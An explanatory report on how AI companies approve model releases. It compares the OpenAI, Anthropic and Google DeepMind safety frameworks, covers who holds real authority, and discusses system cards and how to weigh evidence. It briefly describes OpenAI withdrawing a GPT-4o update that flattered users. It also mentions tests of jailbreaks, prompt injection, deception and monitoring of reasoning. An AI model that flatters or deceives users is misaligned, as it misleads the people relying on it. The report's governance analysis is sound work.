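# How AI Companies Decide to Release Models: The Evidence and Its Reliability

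## What a release decision is and how to weigh evidence about one

A release decision is a company's choice to make an AI model, or an update to one, available to users outside the company, including when to do so and with which safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a survey of gaps in how developers of the most advanced models handle risk, uses the term "deployment decision" for whether, how and under what conditions a system is released. AI developers mostly set their own risk limits and apply them in differing ways, whereas in aviation a public regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets how often a catastrophic accident may happen. AI release decisions therefore depend heavily on what happens inside the company.

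Outsiders seldom see that part. They work from three kinds of documents that companies publish. Safety frameworks set out a company's rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to release them. System cards describe a model's testing, risks and safeguards. Postmortems are companies' accounts of what went wrong in a launch. Outsiders' other sources are press reports, leaked documents, testimony to Congress and lawsuits.

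### From a finished model to a public launch

OpenAI described its release process in unusual detail in May 2025, after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers test many small changes to a model's training separately and then combine them into one candidate model. The candidate goes through "offline" evaluations, which use sets of test questions rather than live users and cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experienced staff also talk with it at length, which the company informally calls "vibe checks".

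Safety evaluations mostly test for direct harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help. OpenAI described these as launch-blocking, meaning that a failure is supposed to stop the release. It used its tests for hallucination (confidently inventing facts) and deception more to track progress. A candidate that may be among the most capable models is also checked for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or bioweapons, and undergoes "red teaming", in which people inside and outside the company attack the model to find its weaknesses.

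If the candidate still looks good, OpenAI runs an A/B test. A small number of users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one. Some outside users therefore have the model before OpenAI announces its launch.

For larger releases, a review body or a group of executives usually reviews the test results before the model is released. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the procedure at Amazon, where the testing team reports any model that crosses a critical threshold to a senior vice president, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and make a "go/no-go decision". The evaluators found no clear mention of anyone whose job is to advise and challenge those leaders. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), experts at the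 company write up their findings and colleagues comment on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer then makes the final decision on how the new model changes the company's risk analysis.

The rollout comes next, often in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists release to limited groups of users, access through company-controlled online services, and licences that forbid certain uses. A company that runs the model on its own computers can also withdraw it. OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on a Thursday, finished on Friday, and the following Monday began restoring the older version, which took about 24 hours. Risk management standards treat the whole sequence as a loop in which the developer reassesses the risk after adding safeguards and, if it is still too high, adds more, halts the release or recalls the model.

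### Several decisions inside one launch

Launching a model usually involves several decisions. With its Mythos models, for example, Anthropic saw signs of very strong abilities early in training, and for the first time it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely, which they began doing on February 24, 2026. After testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, Anthropic chose to give it only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence, and published a system card without a general release.

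In June, Anthropic released two configurations of a newer model with the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card (2026) describes Mythos 5, which is for vetted partners, and Fable 5, which is for everyone and has added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had hoped in April to offer such abilities to all users once its safeguards were strong enough. The company thus made separate decisions, months apart, about who got access, with which protections and when.

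A company can also decide not to release a model. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Model 2, a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic is keeping for internal use. He can think of several good reasons for this, such as the model being specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release, but does not know which applies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that far less is known about internal deployment than about public releases.

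An executive who "approved the launch" may have approved a date while others were still arguing about safeguards. A message that settles the feature list doesn't prove that anyone had signed off on the safety tests. Companies often blur these distinctions when they describe their decisions. For example, Anthropic's account of the decision to release Mythos Preview uses "we" as its subject throughout and doesn't name anyone who gave final approval.

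### Authority on paper and in practice

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) provides the standard terms for describing who was really in charge of a decision. It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. For AI models, formal authority is the right, given to a person or body by a written rule, to approve or stop a release. Real authority is effective control over whether the release happens, regardless of who holds that right.

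In the model, formal and real authority can belong to different people because one may know more than the other. A principal (say, a chief executive) holds the right to decide, and an agent (say, a product team) proposes projects. Each tries to find out what the projects are worth, and the principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. An informed principal picks the project she likes best. An uninformed principal accepts an informed agent's proposal, because on her own she might pick something worse. This rubber-stamping is rational as long as her interests and the agent's overlap to some degree. The agent then has real authority, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

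Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leaders understand a launch well enough to judge it 30% of the time, and that the team has a worked-out proposal 90% of the time. The leaders then make the choice themselves in 30% of cases. In 63% they accept the team's proposal on trust, and in the remaining 7% nobody knows enough to propose anything.

Aghion and Tirole then argue that overload and urgency can both shift control towards the agent. A principal with many units to supervise learns less about each. In their example of urgency, she can start investigating only when the proposal arrives, and every day of checking is a day of lost sales. The sooner a rival product will make this one obsolete, the less time she spends checking and the more likely she is to rubber-stamp the proposal. This fits AI companies fairly well. OpenAI, for example, counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT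 in about a year. In the model, when the two sides' goals differ enough, the agent also does better by withholding what he knows from a principal who could overrule him.

Aghion and Tirole admit that real authority is hard to measure. They suggest using questionnaires, looking at who benefits from decisions, finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek, and counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. The count has to be corrected for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect to be overruled. A safety board that has never blocked a launch may be powerless, or product teams may take it so seriously that they never bring it a model they expect it to block. The theory also attributes deference to ignorance, so it does little to explain why a reviewer who knows exactly what is wrong with a model would approve it because the chief executive wants the launch.

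Sociologists have a different explanation for the gap between written procedures and practice. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many offices, policies and procedures because these are considered proper in law, by the public and by important backers. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. When the procedures conflict with practical demands, the organisation "decouples" them from the work. It keeps the formal structure, but staff settle the actual work informally and managers inspect it lightly, since a close look would put the mismatch on record. In one of their examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

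Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling most where outsiders find the output hard to appraise. An AI company can measure within days whether users like a model, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether the model is safe, so one would expect decoupling, if it occurs, on the safety side. Similar frameworks at many companies are nevertheless weak evidence that the frameworks are ceremonial. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, notes that current research treats similarity among organisations as a possible result of ideas spreading, and useful ideas spread too.

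Decoupling also does not imply bad faith. Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence such procedures generate is "in no way fraudulent", and they take no position on whether loosely coupled organisations are better or worse for society overall. Committed staff may work hard out of public view to get good results.

The record should look somewhat different under the two theories. If the problem is that leaders are uninformed and rushed, they should sometimes overrule the product team when they have time and a good briefing, whereas if the procedure is largely ceremonial, test results should not affect the decision even when there was plenty of time to read them.

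### Broken rules, rules that did not apply, and haste

A company that releases a model without a particular review has broken its own rules only if a rule was in force, covered that launch, and required something the company did not do. Under Amazon's framework, for example, publicly releasing a model above a critical threshold without safeguards in place would be a breach.

Often the rule did not cover the event. In early 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly for tracking, so a poor score alone would not have obliged the company to hold a model back. Checking only whether a company followed its rules can therefore miss caution as well as carelessness. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release even though it said its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this.

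Sometimes a dispute is entirely about whether a rule applied. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk discussion when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites signs that launch partners had the model well before it was announced on April 7, 2026. The post also gives the best reply its author can imagine for Anthropic, which is that the real deployment was the wider access 40 more organisations received on April 7. More facts about who had access when would not settle this, because the two sides would still disagree about what "public deployment" means. The dispute over whether OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had to go before the company's Deployment Safety Board is similar.

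A company can also follow a rule in haste. If its policy requires a review but sets no minimum length, a review done in one afternoon fully complies, and so does the cursory check that Aghion and Tirole predict when a decision is urgent. Length alone is a poor guide to how careful the company was, though. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview sounds short for a model that worried its makers, but it was an extra step that Anthropic had not taken before using any earlier model internally.

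Rules also change, so readers first need to find the version in force on the day of the decision. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic published a substantially different version on February 24, 2026, the day staff first got Mythos Preview, though the shared date does not show that either event caused the other. The company later rewrote two risk thresholds. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the novel weapons threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz expects any leading company to adjust a threshold, or find some way around it,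 when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. If so, clear-cut breaches will be rare, and their absence will be weak evidence of restraint.

### Questions to ask of a source

The first question about any account is whether the speaker saw the events or heard about them. A second-hand account can contain errors from both the original telling and the retelling. Corporate statements make it hard to tell which kind of account they are, because the person who wrote "we decided" may not have been in the meeting.

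The timing of a source also matters. People who recall a launch after learning how it turned out tend to remember warnings as clearer than they were. Messages and meeting minutes written at the time don't have this problem, because their writers did not yet know the outcome. OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4o update a week after the rollout, while a witness in a lawsuit may be speaking years afterwards. Companies may also revise published documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated June 9, but a changelog of June 11 lists corrections, including one to the card's description of a set of safeguards. A reader who wants to know what Anthropic stated on launch day needs the first version.

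It also matters whether the speaker was under oath. In a deposition, lawyers question a witness outside the courtroom and a court reporter records every word. The witness can be punished for lying, and the other side's lawyers can press on a vague answer. An oath doesn't prevent honest mistakes, though, and witnesses can still say they don't remember.

How much weight a statement deserves depends partly on what the speaker stands to gain from it. A company wants trust and customers, a plaintiff wants to win, and a former employee may have a grievance or own shares in the company. Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. For example, OpenAI called its decision to launch the GPT-4o update "the wrong call" and acknowledged that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. Even then, a company may benefit from admitting a fault that it can say it is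 already fixing.

The weight of evidence also depends on who chose what to disclose. The research organisation METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists material that the reviewers had seen but the public had not: five passages missing from the published version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In a lawsuit, each side can compel the other to hand over documents during discovery, so the company no longer has sole control over what is disclosed, but the lawyers still choose which pages to put before the court.

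The last question is whether sources are independent or draw on the same person or document. Three articles that quote the same anonymous employee count as one source. The LessWrong post on Mythos takes its dates from Anthropic's own publications, so readers can use it to test the company's reasoning but not to confirm those dates.

Few sources are strong in every respect. Deposition testimony is sworn, but people give it long after the decision. Chat messages from launch week were written at the time, but they are unsworn, often careless, and leave out whatever people said aloud.

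### How far one piece of evidence should move an opinion

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the strength of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless for that claim. Above 1 it supports the claim, and below 1 it counts against it. To update an opinion, one states it as odds and multiplies:

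odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

This example uses invented numbers to weigh an employee's complaint as evidence that a company rushed a launch. Suppose companies rush one launch in four, and complaints surface after 60% of rushed launches and 20% of unhurried ones, making a complaint three times as likely after a rushed launch. Out of 400 launches, 100 are rushed and 300 are not, and complaints follow 60 launches in each group. A complaint therefore raises the estimated chance that a launch was rushed from 25% to 50%, which is a real change but not close to proof.

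Now a second employee complains. If this person has not spoken to the first, and the same rates of 60% and 20% hold whether or not the first complained, the two ratios of 3 multiply to 9. But if the second complaint is only another newspaper's report of the first, the ratio stays at 3.

| Evidence (invented numbers) | Rushed launches, of 100 | Unhurried launches, of 300 | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the launch was rushed |
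|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complaint | 60 | 60 | 3 | 50% |
| Two independent complaints | 36 | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Two reports of one complaint | 60 | 60 | 3 | 50% |
| No complaint from the first employee | 40 | 240 | 0.5 | 14% |

If there was some doubt that the employee had complained at all, the second report can remove it, provided the newspaper checked. But the report cannot raise the ratio above 3, which is the ratio for a complaint that certainly happened.

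Most real cases fall between full independence and repetition. Two colleagues on the same team, for example, may have talked. Suppose that when the first complains, the second also complains after 80% of rushed launches and 60% of unhurried ones. The second complaint then has a ratio of only 1.33, and the two together have a ratio of 4. Silence is also evidence against a rushed launch, as the last row of the table shows, but it is weak here because 40% of rushed launches produce no complaint.

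Nobody has measured such rates for AI companies, so anyone who uses the method has to guess at them. Guessing is still useful because it requires considering how often the evidence would turn up if the claim were false, a step that is easy to skip. Staff at fast-growing companies often complain about speed, and the more they do so after ordinary launches, the closer the ratio falls to 1. The ratio also depends on the exact claim. A complaint about haste may be strong evidence that a launch was rushed. But if employees are just as likely to complain about haste when the company has followed its rules as when it has broken them, the ratio for the claim that the company broke a rule is 1.

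## What companies' published rules say about who approves a launch

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish safety frameworks, and each gives the final decision on a launch to someone different. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate decides. At Anthropic, two executives decide together. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to an "appropriate governance function" that it doesn't name. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a framework, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It lists version 2.2 for Anthropic and 3.0 for Google DeepMind, both since replaced, so it is useful for identifying which companies have rules but not for checking their current rules.

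### The versions in force in late 2026

OpenAI has two documents, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026. In its announcement of the newer document that day, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach and described the new one as an account of how it meets specific legal duties. OpenAI was still applying the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, when it assessed an upcoming model, Astra, against that framework's cybersecurity threshold in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

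Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a page updated on December 2. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, 2026, introduced "tracked capability levels", which are lower warning thresholds than Google had used before. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, includes assessments against those levels, so Google was using version 3.1 or a successor by then.

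| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, April 15, 2025 | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, April 17, 2026 |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report that colleagues then criticise | Not named |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designated person | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate governance function" |
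| Who can overrule | The board of directors | Not stated, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some Risk Reports | Not stated, though there are "escalation procedures" |
| Who is told | The board's Safety and Security Committee, and employees who ask for a summary | The board and the Trust, after the decision, and at least 200 employees, who see the full report | Government authorities, in some cases of serious unmitigated risk |

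The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body separate from Anthropic's management that helps choose the company's directors.

### OpenAI's review, step by step

The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical", meaning it could create an unprecedented kind of threat, also needs them during development.

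A model covered by the framework first goes through automated tests, and the results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can then conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study. A model over a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which describes how the harm could happen, the protections against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The SAG may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release. Under the framework, the SAG should keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

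The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which an appendix defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. It can also decide without the SAG taking part, because the appendix says the SAG does not have the ability to "filibuster". Such a rule makes sense because an advisory group could otherwise block a launch by never finishing its review. But OpenAI did not limit this power to urgent cases, and leadership doesn't have to record why it decided without the SAG.

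Leadership also appoints the SAG's members to one-year terms and appoints its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Members who want a second term therefore depend on the executive whose launches they review.

The board is the only check on the chief executive in this procedure. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action. However, the framework sets no waiting period between leadership's decision and the launch, so the board could end up reversing a decision after the model is already released.

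Suppose the SAG finds the safeguards for a High model insufficient and the chief executive wants to launch anyway. The main text bars release until the risk is "sufficiently minimized" and makes the SAG responsible for assessing that, but the appendix lets leadership reject the SAG's recommendations. The most natural way to reconcile the two is that the chief executive may disagree with the SAG, judge the safeguards sufficient and release the model without breaking the rules. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the chief executive has formal authority, subject to the board. The SAG may still have a good deal of real authority if leaders usually take its advice, but the framework can't show whether they do.

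Neither of OpenAI's current documents mentions the Deployment Safety Board, which was reviewing releases before OpenAI (2023) introduced the first Preparedness Framework that December.

### What the May 2026 framework adds

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

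To decide whether a risk is acceptable, OpenAI places the model in a tier for each kind of danger, considers how likely and how large the harm would be with safeguards in place, and adds a margin of safety. If the remaining risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model unless further measures reduce it. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI documents why, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this justification. These conditions would be useful to outsiders because they would show in advance what should make the company reconsider. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments, but it doesn't promise to publish the justification.

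The framework gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk. It states that a model within the limits "may be approved", without naming who approves it or accepts the risk. The chapter on responsibility instead makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance with the California act and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance with the European code. The Irish company's directors oversee risk "for EU purposes", but the chapter does not explicitly give them the right to stop a launch. For more detail on how OpenAI makes deployment decisions, the chapter refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework. The 2026 document therefore adds a second overseeing board and more paperwork but leaves the decision with the chief executive.

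### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main approval procedure applies to Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, rather than to individual launches. Experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment and development. Afterwards, they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust.

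A model launched between two Risk Reports goes through a simpler procedure. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving "relevant" deployment decisions, and Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis if it judges a public model significantly more capable than those already analysed. This fits the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which described the officer alone as making the final decision on the model's risk analysis. The officer also interprets the policy, which has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

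Google DeepMind's framework is the least specific about who approves a launch. Under the framework, a model's risk is acceptable if it reaches none of the capability levels. If it reaches one, the governance function must find the remaining risk acceptable before external release. For the more serious "critical" levels, it must also review a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. The three-sentence chapter on governance states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated" but does not identify anyone who holds them. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the chapter "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment. Google may well have a precise internal procedure, but a reader of the framework could not tell whether a particular launch had followed it.

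### Updates, testing time and disagreement

Companies update their models far more often than they launch new ones, and none of the three frameworks requires a full review of every update. OpenAI's framework covers every new frontier model it plans to release and incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability. Someone has to notice the increase before the rule applies, and the SAG decides unclear cases. Google repeats its full assessment only if a new version is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It may use lighter tests to check whether these conditions are met. Under all three frameworks, an update that makes a model flatter its users more without making it more capable would not obviously trigger a review.

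None of the frameworks sets a minimum length for testing, so none entitles a safety team to more time than it is given. OpenAI's 2025 text emphasizes automated tests that suit "a faster cadence" of releases, with slower studies where the SAG wants them. Anthropic's rules contain several time limits, but not for testing. For example, outside reviewers of a Risk Report have 30 days to comment. A review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Even then, the two executives can decide before the review is finished.

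The companies' rules on recording and sharing disagreement differ. OpenAI commits to documenting the SAG's decision and reasoning but does not mention minority views, and because the chair can decide for the group, a recommendation may not show that members disagreed. Anthropic's rule is better here because internal criticism of a Risk Report must go to the board and the Trust, though it need not be published. Google's framework has no rule on recording dissent.

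If leaders overrule their safety advisers, outsiders may never learn of it from the company. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments and any other decisive information, but it may redact or summarise what it publishes. A chief executive who rejected the SAG's advice could publish reasons for the launch without mentioning that advice. An overruling would be harder to hide from employees, who can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. Employees who read that summary would know if a launch went ahead against the SAG's recommendation.

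### When a rival's release permits looser safeguards

All three companies' rules take competitors' behaviour into account, reasoning that a safeguard protects the world less if an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere without it. Under a clause on "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

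Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. If OpenAI lowered its rate to 60%, its safeguards would still be more protective than the rival's. The only remaining limit would be the judgment about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

When the SAG assesses ordinary safeguards, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A rival's release can therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without any formal adjustment, and the duty to announce an adjustment would not obviously apply. Google likewise considers the abilities and protections of other public models when it assesses risk. Under its framework, for example, Google's release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models have few protections. Google has no special duty to announce when this argument is decisive.

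Anthropic requires more procedure when it uses this argument. If a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. If the company also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, the report has to explain how the comparison affected the assessment. Anthropic has also committed to delay in two situations involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it at least matches them. Anthropic does not promise to delay in the more likely situation between these two, a close race in which some competitors are careless or nobody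 can tell how careful they are.

### How the rules have changed

The largest change in any of these documents came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The previous version (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. GovAI thought it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep promises that a company wouldn't honour in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

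Four smaller revisions followed by July. Version 3.2 gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But version 3.4 cut the guaranteed readership of the full, unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Version 3.3, which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, took effect on May 26, two weeks before the date on the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the April text is the wrong one for judging that launch.

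The two reports to the SAG and the clause on rivals date from OpenAI's 2025 revision. OpenAI also dropped persuasion as a tracked risk in that revision, saying that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. The post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that society could not deal with persuasion at the original framework's Critical level, even with warning. The 2026 framework brought back a related danger as "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI calls exploratory and thinks it may handle best by monitoring models after release. Google has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, according to Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, and the lower thresholds in the latest version bring more models under review.

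Who can change the rules matters as much as who applies them. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and sends a recommendation through the standard decision-making process. The chief executive therefore decides on both rule changes and launches, and the board can step in on either. Material updates to the 2026 framework go to two boards "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish them with reasons within 30 days. Anthropic is stricter because its board must approve any change after consulting the Trust.

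### How much a framework proves

A published framework is good evidence of what a company has committed to do, but weak evidence of what happened before a particular launch. The Preparedness Framework shows that OpenAI's chief executive had the right to approve a model in 2026, but not whether the SAG saw the final version, how long it had to review it or what it advised.

The frameworks still deserve some weight, because a public promise gives critics a standard to apply, and companies sometimes apply it to themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its policy, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that lacked some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic, 2026). Staff must have compared the company's conduct with the text in some detail to find a three-day delay. Anthropic's remedy is less reassuring,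 because the company revised the policy in three of the four cases, including by lengthening the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

OpenAI also has a legal reason to describe its rules accurately. The 2026 framework is its official one under the California act, so a false statement in it could lead to action by a regulator as well as embarrass the company. It is less clear how far this protection covers the approval procedure, because the details are in the Preparedness Framework, which covers OpenAI's own approach beyond the legal minimum. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and deals with legal requirements in separate documents.

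The frameworks also give employees written rules to cite when they object to a launch, which strengthens their position. Managers who know this may avoid the conflict in the first place, though outsiders would have almost no way to see that effect. Staff at both companies can report suspected violations. At Anthropic they can do so anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on the reports. An outside party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

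Many of the most important terms in these rules are vague. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk, and Google's must reduce it to "an acceptable level". Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 structure more sensible than the old one, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

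On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that after several days of testing it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. This is decent evidence that the framework affects what the company does, although the account is OpenAI's own. But the case also shows that the rule leaves room for interpretation. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, yet the announcement describes how development would continue. OpenAI could reply that it had only failed to rule out the threshold, or that the new controls were the required standard. The first reply is hard to reconcile with the 2026 framework,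 in which OpenAI reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. The announcement does not address whether the framework required a halt, and it attributes the conclusion about Astra to "us" rather than to the SAG or the chief executive.

A company can also be stricter than its rules. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, describes its new measures as voluntary steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Two days after the announcement, the July version of the policy was still current, so anyone relying on that text alone would have missed the most important restriction on Anthropic's releases.

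The discretion that the rules give leaders also limits what compliance can prove. OpenAI can follow its Preparedness Framework whether its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) supported or opposed a launch, so the company's compliance is almost no evidence that its safety advisers agreed.

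## What system cards and their dates show

A system card covers one model or a pair of related ones, whereas a company's safety framework covers all its launches. Google calls its version a model card. Cards usually come out around the time the public gets access. They are the fullest public record of what a company had learned about a model, and outsiders can use their dates to roughly reconstruct the order of events.

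### What a card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a typical recent example. It begins with a safety overview and short chapters on the training data and OpenAI's internal use of the model. It then presents test results on attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules ("jailbreaks"), instructions hidden in material the model reads ("prompt injection"), health advice, invented facts, deception of users, and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. The assessment of severe risks under the Preparedness Framework starts on page 71.

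Google divides this material between a short model card and a separate report on severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, covers weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. Its cover gives only a month, November 2025, so readers can't tell from it whether the report was available on launch day.

Cards also vary widely in depth. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven companies had reported about tests for biological and chemical dangers. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 Opus described more than ten such tests and compared the model's results with those of people and other AI systems. Google's documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro were moderately detailed, and DeepSeek reported no such tests for R1. The comparison covers only what companies disclosed,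 and a company may have run tests that it didn't report.

Cards contain much less about who decided what. An exception is the card for OpenAI's April 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, where the company recorded that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and found that neither model reached the High threshold. This is evidence that the group saw the results, but not of how long it had to review them or what it advised about the launch. In the equivalent passage of the November 2026 GPT-6.2 card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI wrote only "we determined", without naming a group.

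*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, proposes a useful test for a system card. A reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader has to trust the company's judgement.

Even a detailed card leaves a lot to judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold, although Mowshowitz thinks this usually produces good decisions. He agrees with the company that its November 2026 model had not crossed its second biological threshold. But he rejects its conclusion about the threshold for automating AI research, because METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was speeding up Anthropic's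 research by a factor of about 1.9.

### Which dates can be compared

The date on which someone approved a model's launch is rarely public, so outsiders have to look for five other dates as proxies: when people outside the company could first use the model, when the company published the system card, when it revised the card, when outside testers got access, and when they finished testing.

The first date is harder to determine than it seems. GPT-4.1, for example, was on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, for two weeks before OpenAI announced it. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that it had appeared there under the codename Quasar. People who used it during those weeks did not know whose model it was.

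Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has at least two release dates. Google launched an "experimental" version on March 25, 2025. Users of Google's AI Studio and paying subscribers to the Gemini app could use it, according to the launch text that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* gives June 17, 2025, as the date of general availability, the stage at which a company treats a product as finished.

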